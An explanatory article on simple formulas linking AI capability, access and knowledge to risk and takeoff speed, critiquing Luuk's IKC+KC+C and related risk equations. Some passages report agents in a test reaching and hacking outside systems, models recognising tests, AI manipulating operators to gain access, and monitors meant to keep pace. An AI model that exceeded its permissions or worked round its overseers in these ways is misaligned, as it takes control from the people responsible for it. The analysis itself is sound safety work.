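# Simple formulas linking AI capability and real-world action to risk and takeoff speed

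## What are these formulas trying to capture?

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on a short equation. Some equations estimate how much harm an AI system could do, usually from how capable it is and how much of the world it can reach. Some combine the probabilities of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. Others describe how quickly AI would improve once AI systems did much of the work of improving it. Nearly all are toy models, which are deliberately simplified equations meant to show how a few quantities interact rather than to predict exact values.

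Comparing two imaginary systems shows why a formula linking capability and real-world action to risk would be useful. The first can solve research problems that defeat the best human scientists, but it runs on an isolated computer and can only type answers to questions from a small team. The second is mediocre at everything and makes mistakes that a trained engineer would catch, but a utility company lets it open and close the breakers of a national power grid. As described, the second system is more dangerous, because a single bad decision could black out cities. But if the team connected the first system to an automated laboratory, or started following its instructions without understanding them, most people would consider it the more dangerous one, and they would struggle to say at what point they changed their minds.

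Anyone who writes the judgement as an equation has to state how ability and access combine, and a critic can then challenge that specific step. The philosopher David Chalmers defends formal argument on similar grounds. In *The Singularity* (2010), he sets out speculative claims as premises and conclusions so that readers can see exactly what an opponent must deny and what follows from denying it.

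### The terms

Capability is how well an AI system performs cognitive tasks. Most of the formulas treat it as a single number, which is a large assumption. Chalmers accepts it only to get his argument started. Whether anyone can measure such a number is a separate problem.

Access to action is the set of actions a system can carry out in the world through its tools, permissions, physical equipment and authority. Some authors call these actions "affordances". Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, uses the term "control" in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) for the actions a system is both permitted and able to execute. The grid controller has a great deal of access. The question-answerer has very little, but still some, because people may act on what it types. Luuk likewise expects negligible impact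 only from an agent that can neither act on the world nor communicate.

Impact is the size of the change a system makes in the world, good or bad, so a controller that prevents a blackout also has an impact. Risk can mean either the probability of a harm or that probability multiplied by the harm's size, and writers often conflate the two. Suppose controller A has a 1% chance per year of causing a £10 billion blackout, while controller B has a 10% chance per year of causing a £100 million fault. B is ten times as likely to cause harm, but A's expected loss is ten times as large, at £100 million a year compared with £10 million.

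Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching people to far exceeding them, or in which its effects go from modest to transformative. The shorter that period is, the faster the takeoff.

### Three families of formula

The simplest formulas are products, such as risk = capability × access. Luuk's more elaborate version is IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control. Each term represents one way a system can affect the world.

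Another family of formulas treats a catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all happen. Luuk lists six conditions for a sudden AI catastrophe, from the existence of a superintelligent agent, through the rapid acquisition of knowledge and control, to their misuse. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of each condition, given that the earlier ones have been met. Six steps at 80% each give about 26%, which is much lower than most people guess when they hear that every step is likely.

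The remaining family is growth equations, which link the rate at which AI improves to how good it already is. Most claims about takeoff speed come from these equations. Ord (2026) reports in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that computer scientists were writing such equations by 1985. Economists have since adapted their own models of technological growth to the same purpose. The best-known version in words comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes the rate of improvement as the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it.

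### Adding, multiplying and compounding

Three pieces of mathematics do most of the work in these formulas, and small numbers are enough to show all of them.

Choosing whether a formula multiplies or adds capability and access decides in advance whether it rates a sealed superintelligence as safe. Suppose the brilliant question-answerer has a capability of 9 and, to take an extreme case, an access of 0, while the grid controller has a capability of 3 and an access of 8. If danger is the product of the two scores, the question-answerer gets 0 and the controller gets 24. If danger is the sum, they get 9 and 11, which is nearly a tie. If the question-answerer then becomes ten times more capable, its product is still 0, but its sum rises to 90, which makes it far more dangerous than the controller.

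In a product, the effect of changing one factor also depends on the level of the other. Each extra point of access adds 9 to the question-answerer's danger but only 3 to the controller's. The policy implication of a product formula is that the most intelligent systems need the tightest permissions. Luuk's formula, IKC + KC + C, both multiplies and adds. Control appears in every term, so setting it to zero makes the total zero. Setting intelligence to zero removes only the first term, so an unintelligent system with great authority still scores high.

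Some rates of change depend on the current level. An animal population, for example, grows faster as it gets larger, because more animals have more young. Suppose an AI system starts with a capability of 100. After a year, it reaches 220 if it gains 10 points a month, but 314 if it gains 10% of its current level each month, because every gain enlarges the next one. The second pattern can be written as dA/dt = kA, where A is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which A changes, and k is a constant that sets the pace. A more general form is dA/dt = kA^p, where the power p, called the growth exponent, determines how strongly current capability affects further growth. Doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement when p = 1 and quadruples it when p = 2.

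Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. When the percentage itself keeps rising, growth is superexponential. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Starting from 100, it reaches 110, 132 and then 172, while steady 10% growth would take it to 133. If the pattern continues for another three months, it reaches 577, compared with 177 under steady growth.

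Ord takes a more extreme case from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Computing speed has historically doubled every two years. Suppose that AI systems take over the research behind this trend and run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, never exceeds four. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take about a day and a half less than four years, compared with twenty years at the original pace.

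Growth of this last kind is singular, meaning that it would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation held throughout. Superexponential growth need not be singular. For example, a quantity that grows by 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on, is still finite at any fixed date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation may describe part of the process well, but that some physical or practical limit will make it fail before the quantity becomes infinite.

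### From Good's argument to takeoff speed

The classic argument for such runaway growth contains no equation. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Repeating this step leads to what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

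Chalmers separates this from the "speed explosion" in Solomonoff's example. Running the same mind on ever faster processors would give a speed explosion with no gain in intelligence, while more intelligent machines might arrive steadily, one every ten years. But the two work well together. Chalmers imagines that each generation of machines needs two years of its own subjective time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Because speed doubles, each generation needs half as much calendar time as the last. By the tenth successor, just short of four calendar years in, the machines would be about a thousand times faster but only 2.6 times more intelligent.

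Good's reasoning implies a direction of change but not how fast it would happen. In restating it, Chalmers stipulates that superintelligence would follow "soon after" the first machines to surpass every human. He cautiously takes "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. Superintelligence here means a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

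Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the labels that most later writers use for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one. The labels cause confusion because writers define them differently. Luuk applies "slow" to anything that takes months to years, which is Bostrom's moderate range. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes roughly two decades to double, so a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would still be the fastest economic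 growth in history.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

This confusion arises partly because Bostrom defines takeoff by what AI can do, while Christiano defines it by what AI does to the world. *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023) distinguishes capability takeoff, the rise of AI from roughly human level to far above it, from impact takeoff, the passage from significant effects on the world to transformative ones, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Davidson measures capability takeoff mainly by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. One of his measures of impact takeoff is the time it takes world economic growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year.

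A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can happen without the other. If AI passes human level within months, but the regulation and safety concerns keeping it out of hospitals, courts and factories ease only over several decades, capability takeoff is fast and impact takeoff is slow. If capability rises gradually but each new system is easier to adopt than the last, the delay between invention and use shrinks and the effects arrive close together, so impact takeoff is fast even though capability takeoff is slow. Davidson gives an extreme version in which regulation prevents AI from having almost any economic effect until a system with goals of its own suddenly and forcibly disempowers humanity.

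Past technologies have taken effect after both long and short delays. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, notes that American manufacturing waited two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity for sector-wide productivity gains. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. The comparison is a little unfair, since signing up for a website is much easier than rebuilding a factory around electric motors. But it explains how a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

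The gap between the two takeoffs depends largely on how much AI systems can act in the world. A lab may have a very capable system that has no permission yet to act outside it. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find this case especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of the progress until the lab decided to deploy the system. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably the more important of the two and also harder to forecast, because more things influence it.

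### What people use the formulas for

These formulas can help people decide what to restrict. If danger is a product of capability and access, halving a system's access reduces danger as much as halving its capability, and may be far easier. Luuk concludes that governments and companies should focus more on limiting what systems may do and which secrets they can read than on how intelligent they are. This ranking comes partly from computer simulations and partly from the formula itself, which has control in every term.

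Growth equations are more relevant to how urgent safety work is. Davidson argues that a faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. It also gives researchers less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still too weak to do great harm. Progress has less time to spread between countries and companies, so a single actor is more likely to gain an overwhelming lead. For a given difficulty of building human-level AI, though, a faster takeoff goes with human-level AI arriving later, because the weaker systems that come before it do less to speed up research.

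The equations also bear on how fast development should be allowed to go. Ord mentions monthly speed limits on capability, compulsory pauses at set levels, and bans on some ways of using AI to improve AI. A speed limit relies on a formula, even if legislators don't realize it. A cap of 10 points a month would let the system in the earlier example reach 220 after a year, while a cap of 10% a month would let it reach 314, and the monthly increase it allows would keep growing.

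## Is danger the product of capability and access to the world?

Multiplying capability by access is a simplified version of a method that flood engineers have used for more than a century. They estimate how often a river will reach a dangerous level, how likely the defences are to fail when it does, and how much damage would follow, then multiply the three. If a dangerous flood comes in 1% of years, the town's levee fails in 20% of such floods, and each failure costs £500 million, the risk is 0.01 × 0.2 × £500 million, or £1 million a year. Risk here means expected loss, which engineers can compare with what floods have actually cost because it is measured in pounds per year.

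The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces the method to forecasts of flooding on the Thames. American security agencies later applied it to terrorism, and writers on AI have since borrowed it. The AI versions still multiply factors together, but mostly without units.

### The equations

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) write Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. Hazard is how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The owners of a chemical plant, for example, can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, or vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing.

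Hendrycks and Mazeika sort AI safety research in the same way. Giving AI systems safer goals reduces the hazard, monitoring them reduces exposure, and making them robust to attacks and unusual situations reduces vulnerability. But they call the equation "notional" and say the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact. Researchers can use the equation to see where a project fits, but Hendrycks and Mazeika don't expect anyone to calculate with it.

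Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest dividing the product by people's ability to cope with an accident. They conclude that the risk would be limitless if people lost control of a powerful AI system, because that ability might then be zero. But the equation gives no answer for a perfectly sealed system that nobody could stop if it escaped. Exposure and the ability to cope are both zero in that case, and zero divided by zero is undefined. The equation therefore can't rate the kind of system that people most disagree about.

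The security version of the formula is Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, applies it to AI. Threat refers to the actors who might cause harm, vulnerability to the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence to the harm that would follow. The report further defines Threat as Intent × Capability. Under this formula, a hostile group with no weapons poses no threat, and neither does an armed group with no wish to attack.

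Control also appears in the report's account of AI as a source of threat, but neither formula has a symbol for it. It matters because losing it would change both vulnerability and threat. If the people overseeing a powerful AI system miss something, that is a vulnerability, and if the system then pursues its own aims, it also becomes a threat. The report accepts that the line between the two can blur, and describes its formula as a heuristic, not a literal equation.

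Access to action falls under different terms in these formulas. Some of it counts as exposure, as in Hendrycks and Mazeika's example of keeping outside contractors out of rooms that hold sensitive data. In the security version, part of it falls under capability (what an actor can do) and part under vulnerability (what defenders have left open).

### Conditions that must all hold

Other writers list the properties that would make an AI system dangerous without writing an equation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) name three: intelligence, affordances (the means to act) and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. A system is goal-directed if it prefers some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A language model trained only to predict text has no such preferences,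 though further training as a helpful assistant typically gives it some.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs all three properties to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most of those scenarios. They compare a system without affordances to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a broad range of tasks) and intelligence (doing cognitive tasks well). Aguirre wants developers of systems that combine all three to face strict liability, which would make them pay for any harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers of systems that lack one of the properties would face lighter rules.

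Aguirre's list leaves out access, and autonomy is not a substitute for it. A thermostat acts without supervision but can do almost nothing, while a closely supervised system may run a power station. The mediocre AI system that controls a national grid's breakers could black out cities, yet it would fall outside Aguirre's definition because it is not very intelligent. The list suits Aguirre's main worry, that AI will replace people and slip out of their control, but it is a poor guide to ordinary accidents.

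"All three are needed" gives the same verdict as a product only when each property is either fully present or fully absent. Bengio and colleagues say that each of their properties is a matter of degree, and with partial values the result depends on the rule used to combine them. Suppose all three properties stand at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their product is 0.125. Another rule under which all three are needed sets danger equal to the lowest value, which is 0.5. If intelligence alone then rises to 1, the product doubles but the lowest value stays the same, so the choice of rule determines whether progress in intelligence alone is a reason to worry. The argument that all three are necessary does not settle which rule is right.

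### When capability brings access with it

The simplest product is capability times access, with each on a scale from 0 to 1. A very capable system in near isolation scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a weaker one with wide permissions scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

This calculation assumes that a developer can change capability or access without changing the other. But people tend to give better systems more to do, and better systems may also find more ways to act. A simple way to model this is to set access to 0.1 + 0.8 × capability. The table compares such a system with one whose access stays at 0.5.

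| Capability | Danger if access stays at 0.5 | Access if it grows with capability | Danger if access grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Raising capability from 0.5 to 0.9 makes danger 1.8 times as large if access is fixed, but about three times as large if access grows with capability. Substituting the formula for access gives danger = 0.1 × capability + 0.8 × capability². The squared term soon outweighs the linear one, so danger rises almost with the square of capability.

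The 0.8 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were 0.1, a system with a capability of 0.9 would have an access of only 0.19 and a danger of 0.17. A developer who wants to contain a system therefore has to know both what permissions it has today and how fast its access would grow as it improved.

### Can removing one factor make a capable system safe?

If danger is a product, a developer can make a system safe by bringing any one factor close to zero. This is attractive because developers can keep the capability that customers pay for. Bengio and colleagues build on this idea in proposing a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely an answer is to be true, with no goals of its own and almost no choice about its output. Aguirre's "Tool AI" could also be very capable, as long as it did not combine autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence. Hendrycks and Mazeika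 borrow a more modest measure from other safety-critical industries, which is to give each system only the permissions its task requires.

How close to zero one factor needs to be depends on the others. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a £1 million accident is an expected loss of £1,000, which a company might accept, but the same chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives.

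A more basic objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system could obtain whatever it lacked. Bengio and colleagues supply much of the case for this. An AI system on an isolated computer can still influence the people who operate it, and if it is skilled at persuasion or hacking, it can act through those people and through any digitally controlled machinery. They also point out that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely, so restricting a system to the internet is less strict than it may sound. Locked-in syndrome is also a less clear case of zero access than they suggest. Many people with the condition can still move their eyes, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking.

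AI systems have already gone beyond the access that people meant them to have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test environment reached and hacked outside systems, an incident that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A formula that used only the access those agents were meant to have would have underestimated the danger they posed.

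People can also supply the missing goals. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn their question-answering system into an agent without changing the system itself. The user would ask it what to do next, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again.

Defenders of the proposal can reply that an intelligent system does not seek access unless something directs it to. The toy model can represent this by multiplying the growth term by goal-directedness, again from 0 to 1: access = 0.1 + 0.8 × goal-directedness × capability. With no goals, access stays at 0.1 however capable the system becomes, and at a capability of 0.9 danger is back to 0.09. This answers the worry about a system that seeks access for itself, but not the worry that people will connect the system to more and more equipment because it is useful.

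Bengio and colleagues argue that removing one factor would be enough, but their design restricts both goals and affordances so that some protection remains if one restriction fails. They also want a second AI system to block dangerous actions, and insist that it be at least as capable as the system it monitors. Aguirre similarly asks for control that keeps up with capability.

Those conditions mean that a good part of the objection is correct. If the guard has to improve whenever the guarded system does, access depends on capability, or more exactly on how far capability exceeds the defences. Limiting access can still make a particular system much safer, but the product formula wrongly implies that a limit that holds for this year's system will also hold for next year's.

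### Why the factors may not multiply

Some of the most detailed criticism of these formulas comes from the study of terrorism. American agencies were using Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence to decide which buildings and networks to protect when the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Cox objects that the formula ignores correlations between its factors, that the resulting risks cannot simply be added up, and that its inputs are subjective and ambiguous. He also objects that using it means assigning probabilities to the actions of intelligent opponents, who adapt.

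The correlation between capability and access matters because the product of two averages generally differs from the average of the products. Imagine two companies with two AI systems each. Company A's stronger system has a capability of 0.8 and access of 0.2, while its weaker system has a capability of 0.2 and access of 0.8. Company B's stronger system has 0.75 on both measures, and its weaker system has 0.15 on both.

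An inspector who knows only the averages would multiply 0.5 by 0.5 to get 0.25 for company A, and 0.45 by 0.45 to get about 0.20 for company B, and would conclude that A is more dangerous. Multiplying capability by access for each system and then averaging the results reverses the order. A's systems each score 0.16, so they average 0.16, while B's score 0.56 and 0.02, an average of 0.29. The gap between the two methods is the covariance, which measures how far capability and access rise and fall together. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that such reversals are enough to disprove the claim that the formula reliably shows where to spend money on defence.

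The National Research Council accepts that when the factors are correlated, analysts could in principle estimate each one conditionally on the others and still multiply them. A harder problem is that the damage from losing several parts of a network also depends on which parts fail together. If a hospital has two generators, losing one may do no harm, but losing both may kill patients, so adding up the risks of losing each generator separately would miss the danger.

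Adaptive opponents are a harder problem, because the estimate can change what they do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the list chooses the third, because the defenders will be ready for the top two and the bottom two probably won't work. Whatever order the experts choose, the attacker never carries out the attacks they rank as most likely.

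Keeping the list secret does not solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can strike one of two targets. Attack A has a 30% chance of success, attack B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting them to 200,000 at either target. A simple calculation predicts attack B because it is more likely to work, so a defender relying on that calculation would put everything into defending against B.

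But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. If it will, which has a 60% chance, the attacker chooses B. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Heavy defence against B saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000). Light defence against both saves 576,000, because it also helps when the attacker switches to A.

Unlike an earthquake, an AI system might respond to a risk assessment and look for weak points. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some models recognise when they are being tested, which makes their test results harder to interpret. A person misusing an AI system can also study its safeguards and try whichever route the developer has neglected.

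Cox's preferred alternative is for the defender to work out the opponent's best response to each available defence, then pick the defence that leaves the least harm after that response. Suppose a hostile system could do 50 units of harm by email or 40 by running code, and will take whichever route does more. With the same effort, the developer can either block email completely or halve the harm from both routes. Halving both is better because it leaves 25 units of harm, whereas a system blocked from email would switch to running code and do 40. A developer who assumed that the system would keep trying to use email would wrongly expect blocking it to prevent all the harm.

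### Multiplying scores from 1 to 5

Many organisations have no probabilities to multiply, so they score each factor from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. This makes no sense if the scores show only an order, because a capability of 4 is then higher than a capability of 2 but not necessarily twice as high.

Suppose one system scores 2 for capability and 4 for access, while another scores 3 for both. Their products are 8 and 9, so the second looks more dangerous. If the five levels are relabeled 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, the products become 10 and 9, and the first looks more dangerous, even though the levels are in the same order and we know nothing new about either system. A ranking that depends on the labels is little use for comparing the systems. The toy model's values of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same weakness until someone defines the quantity that a capability of 0.9 is a fraction of.

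Precise figures can hide how unclear a score's meaning is. The National Research Council saw an illustration, using made-up data for central Chicago, in which a security index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after improvements to several sites. Officials described this as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The Council could not tell whether that meant 31% less expected damage, 31% fewer casualties or something else. It also noted that if each score were wrong by 20%, the true values could be 63 before the improvements and 55 after, which would reverse the result. The index averaged scores rather than multiplying them, but the meaning of a product of scores is no clearer.

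### What the formula is still good for

Despite its criticism, the National Research Council found threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable way to break risk into parts, provided that analysts treat risk as some function of the three without assuming that the function is a product. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short briefing for policymakers, uses the same looser wording.

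The Council accepted the product for natural hazards. Engineers have long records of floods and earthquakes, can test their models against later events, and know roughly how uncertain their estimates are, even though the uncertainty is often a factor of 3 to 10. Natural hazards also don't adapt to defences. Estimates of AI risk have none of these advantages yet, except perhaps for routine faults in systems that thousands of people use in the same way every day.

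Defenders of the formula also value it as a checklist. *Converging Risks* gives the example of polio, where global vaccination campaigns greatly reduced both people's vulnerability and the effective threat from the virus. This lowered the overall risk even though the virus still exists. During the Cold War, hotlines made governments less vulnerable to misunderstandings, and later treaties limited the possible consequences by reducing arsenals. A policymaker who thinks only about how capable AI systems are becoming might overlook equivalent measures, such as securing the networks an AI system could attack or preparing hospitals to work without those networks.

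When one of their opponents quoted the saying that "all models are wrong, but some are useful", Brown and Cox replied that nobody has shown that using this model to set priorities against terrorists produces better results than chance. That is a strong argument against ranking AI systems by multiplying scores, but a much weaker one against using the factors to find forgotten safeguards, since a checklist can be useful without any multiplication.

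## What does the formula IKC + KC + C say about intelligence, knowledge and control?

Luuk proposes that safeguards first restrict what AI systems can do, then what they know, and only then how intelligent they are. The argument starts with the formula IKC + KC + C, which Luuk calls the "competence circuit". The formula splits capability into intelligence (I) and knowledge (K), and treats control (C), Luuk's term for access to action, as a separate factor. Each factor is scored from 0 to 1, so the total ranges from 0 to 3. The total has no unit and represents a system's impact on the world, good or bad.

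### What the three letters measure

Luuk defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks hypotheses that prove true, compared with another system that has the same knowledge and computing budget. Suppose two systems each suggest three compounds that might kill a bacterium, listing the most promising first, and a laboratory tests them all. Compounds that work earn more points the higher they are listed, say 3, 2 and 1. A system whose first and third compounds work scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67, while one whose second compound alone works scores 2 out of 6, or 0.33. The system with the higher average score over many such tasks is more intelligent.

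Holding knowledge fixed prevents a system from seeming intelligent just because it has read the answer. But the score depends only on whether each suggestion passes its test, so three ideas that each improve a battery by 1% score the same as three that each double its capacity.

Knowledge is everything relevant that a system can look up without running new experiments or gaining new permissions. A web page it is allowed to open counts, but a file it would have to hack into does not, because Luuk treats hacking as a gain in control that then increases knowledge. K = 1 means that the system knows enough to make full use of whatever control it has, so the amount of knowledge required depends on the equipment it controls. Pressing a single button takes very little knowledge, while running a machine that needs hundreds of operations in an exact order takes a great deal.

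C = 1 means the most control that physics and institutions allow. Luuk gives no rule for turning the set of actions open to a system into a number. An assistant that can send a million different emails has more actions available than a system that can only open a dam's floodgates, but few people would give the assistant the higher control score.

### From four axioms to three terms

Luuk derives the formula from four assumptions:

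1. Knowledge limits what intelligence can achieve.
2. Control limits what knowledge can achieve.
3. Control can have large effects even without understanding.
4. Procedures can substitute for intelligence.

The product IKC represents discovery, in which the system works out something new and acts on it. A product is the simplest term that falls to zero when either knowledge or control is missing. KC represents the use of known procedures, as when a laboratory robot follows a published recipe. C alone represents direct control, as when a system with authority over a power grid opens the wrong breakers.

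Luuk defends the first axiom with the example of Archimedes, who was probably as gifted as Gauss or Einstein but discovered neither the normal distribution nor relativity. He lacked algebraic notation, calculus, detailed records of planetary motion and the results of the Michelson–Morley experiment, which measured the speed of light in different directions and helped prompt special relativity. If prehistoric knowledge is step 0 and relativity is step 1,000, Luuk places Archimedes at roughly step 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. The numbers are only illustrative, but it is hard to believe anyone could have covered the 800 steps between Archimedes and Einstein in one lifetime.

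An earlier paper, *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), similarly distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. A modern engineer can do far more than Archimedes could, but not because of a better brain.

The Archimedes argument is strongest for physics, where thought could not have replaced the missing measurements. It is weaker for mathematics. People invented algebraic notation and calculus by thinking, so Archimedes mostly lacked time there, and a system that thinks thousands of times faster might fill such gaps itself. Luuk accepts mathematics as an exception, but replies that searching for proofs also takes time and that a theorem gives nobody physical control until someone builds something with it. However, other Greeks of the period had much the same knowledge as Archimedes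 and did not find the volume of a sphere, so intelligence made a large difference even with knowledge fixed.

For the third axiom, Luuk points to rulers of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and did enormous harm, despite understanding little about economics, public health or engineering. Officials, engineers and soldiers supplied the missing knowledge and carried out their orders. The example shows that someone with authority can do great harm without being clever, but it doesn't show that such harm can happen without anyone's intelligence or knowledge. A grid controller that opens breakers at random is a purer example of the C term. Luuk also chose rulers who inherited their power, which leaves out people who gained it through intelligence. Napoleon rose from artillery officer to emperor largely through ability, and people worry that AI could gain control in a similar way.

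### Where the ranking comes from

The formula is easier to work with when factored as C × (K × (I + 1) + 1). If the brilliant question-answerer on an isolated computer has I = 0.9, K = 0.8 and C = 0.05, its total is 0.13. If the mediocre system in charge of a power grid has I = 0.3, K = 0.4 and C = 0.7, its total is 1.06. Giving the question-answerer the same control would raise its total to 1.76.

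Luuk's ranking appears when one factor rises from 0 to 1 while the other two stay at 1.

| Factor raised from 0 to 1 | Total before | Total after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Control | 0 | 3 | 3 |

These gains depend only on how many terms each letter appears in, which is one for I, two for K and three for C, because every term has the same weight. Taken literally, the first row means that a superintelligent system with full knowledge and control has only one and a half times the impact of a system with the same knowledge and control but no intelligence. That is hard to accept if the intelligent system could invent a weapon or a cure that no existing procedure would produce.

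Someone who thinks discoveries matter much more could give them a weight of 100, making the formula 100IKC + KC + C. Raising intelligence now adds 100 to the total (from 2 to 102), raising knowledge adds 101 (from 1 to 102), and raising control adds 102 (from 0 to 102). The order is the same as before, but the differences are too small to guide policy. No positive weights can reverse the order in this test, because every term that contains I also contains K, and every term that contains K also contains C.

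Real restrictions seldom remove a factor completely, and the order of the factors can change when a restriction is partial. With the weight of 100, a system with I = 0.2, K = 0.9 and C = 1 has a total of 19.9. Lowering control or knowledge by 0.1 reduces the total to about 18, while lowering intelligence by 0.1 reduces it to 10.9. Even with Luuk's equal weights, a cut of 0.1 in knowledge can reduce impact more than the same cut in control. For a system with I = 1, K = 0.2 and C = 1, the cut in knowledge lowers impact from 1.4 to 1.2, while the cut in control lowers it to 1.26.

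Halving the scores instead of subtracting from them restores Luuk's order, though sometimes by a small margin. In the example with the weight of 100, halving control leaves a total of 9.95, halving knowledge leaves 10.45 and halving intelligence leaves 10.9. A regulator would also need to know how much each cut would cost and how much usefulness would be lost, and the formula includes neither.

### What an "accounting device" can support

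In an appendix to the paper, Luuk presents the sum as an "accounting device" that lists the routes to impact, not as a calibrated law. According to the appendix, any function that rises with each factor and has the same zeros would serve as well as the product. For example, each product could be replaced by its lowest factor, so that IKC becomes the smallest of I, K and C. The table above would not change, because multiplying ones and zeros gives the same answer as taking the lowest. For a system with all three scores at 0.5, however, the total would rise from 0.875 to 1.5.

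As an accounting device, the formula can still support claims about whether the total falls to zero when a factor is missing. For example, the total stays above zero without intelligence, so a law that covers only highly intelligent systems would miss some dangerous ones. But Luuk also wants the sum to help people judge which restriction works best in a given situation, and that requires knowing how large each term is, not only whether it is zero.

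The list of routes may also be incomplete. Luuk's table of safeguards labels social engineering, in which a system manipulates people into giving it access, as IC, but the formula has no IC term. Adding one gives IKC + KC + IC + C, which equals C × (1 + I) × (1 + K). Swapping intelligence and knowledge then leaves the result unchanged, so the formula no longer ranks one above the other.

Luuk could object that manipulating people takes knowledge of them, so IKC already covers it. The paper describes social engineering as a way for intelligence to gain control, which would make it a cause of changes in C rather than a separate kind of impact. This answer is reasonable, but it describes a process that happens over time, and the formula doesn't include time.

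### Does intelligence stop mattering at 1?

By convention, I = 1 is the level beyond which more intelligence makes no real difference in a given setting. For example, nobody can beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses, and a system whose hypotheses all prove true cannot improve its score.

People disagree about how far intelligence can exceed human ability, and a scale that always ends at 1 hides the disagreement. Suppose the best human expert counts as I = 1 and a superintelligent system can reach 100. With full knowledge and control, the expert's total is 3 and the system's is 102. Giving discovery a weight of 100 had the same effect, because stretching the intelligence scale is mathematically equivalent to increasing the weight. Luuk's equal weights therefore amount to an assumption that everything a superintelligent system could discover would add no more impact than following known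 procedures does.

### Can intelligence raise knowledge and control?

The formula gives a system's impact at one moment. Luuk acknowledges that it cannot express the order in which intelligence leads to knowledge and then to control, and uses a separate chain of six conditions to describe that order. Leaving the order out of the formula makes intelligence look less important than it is.

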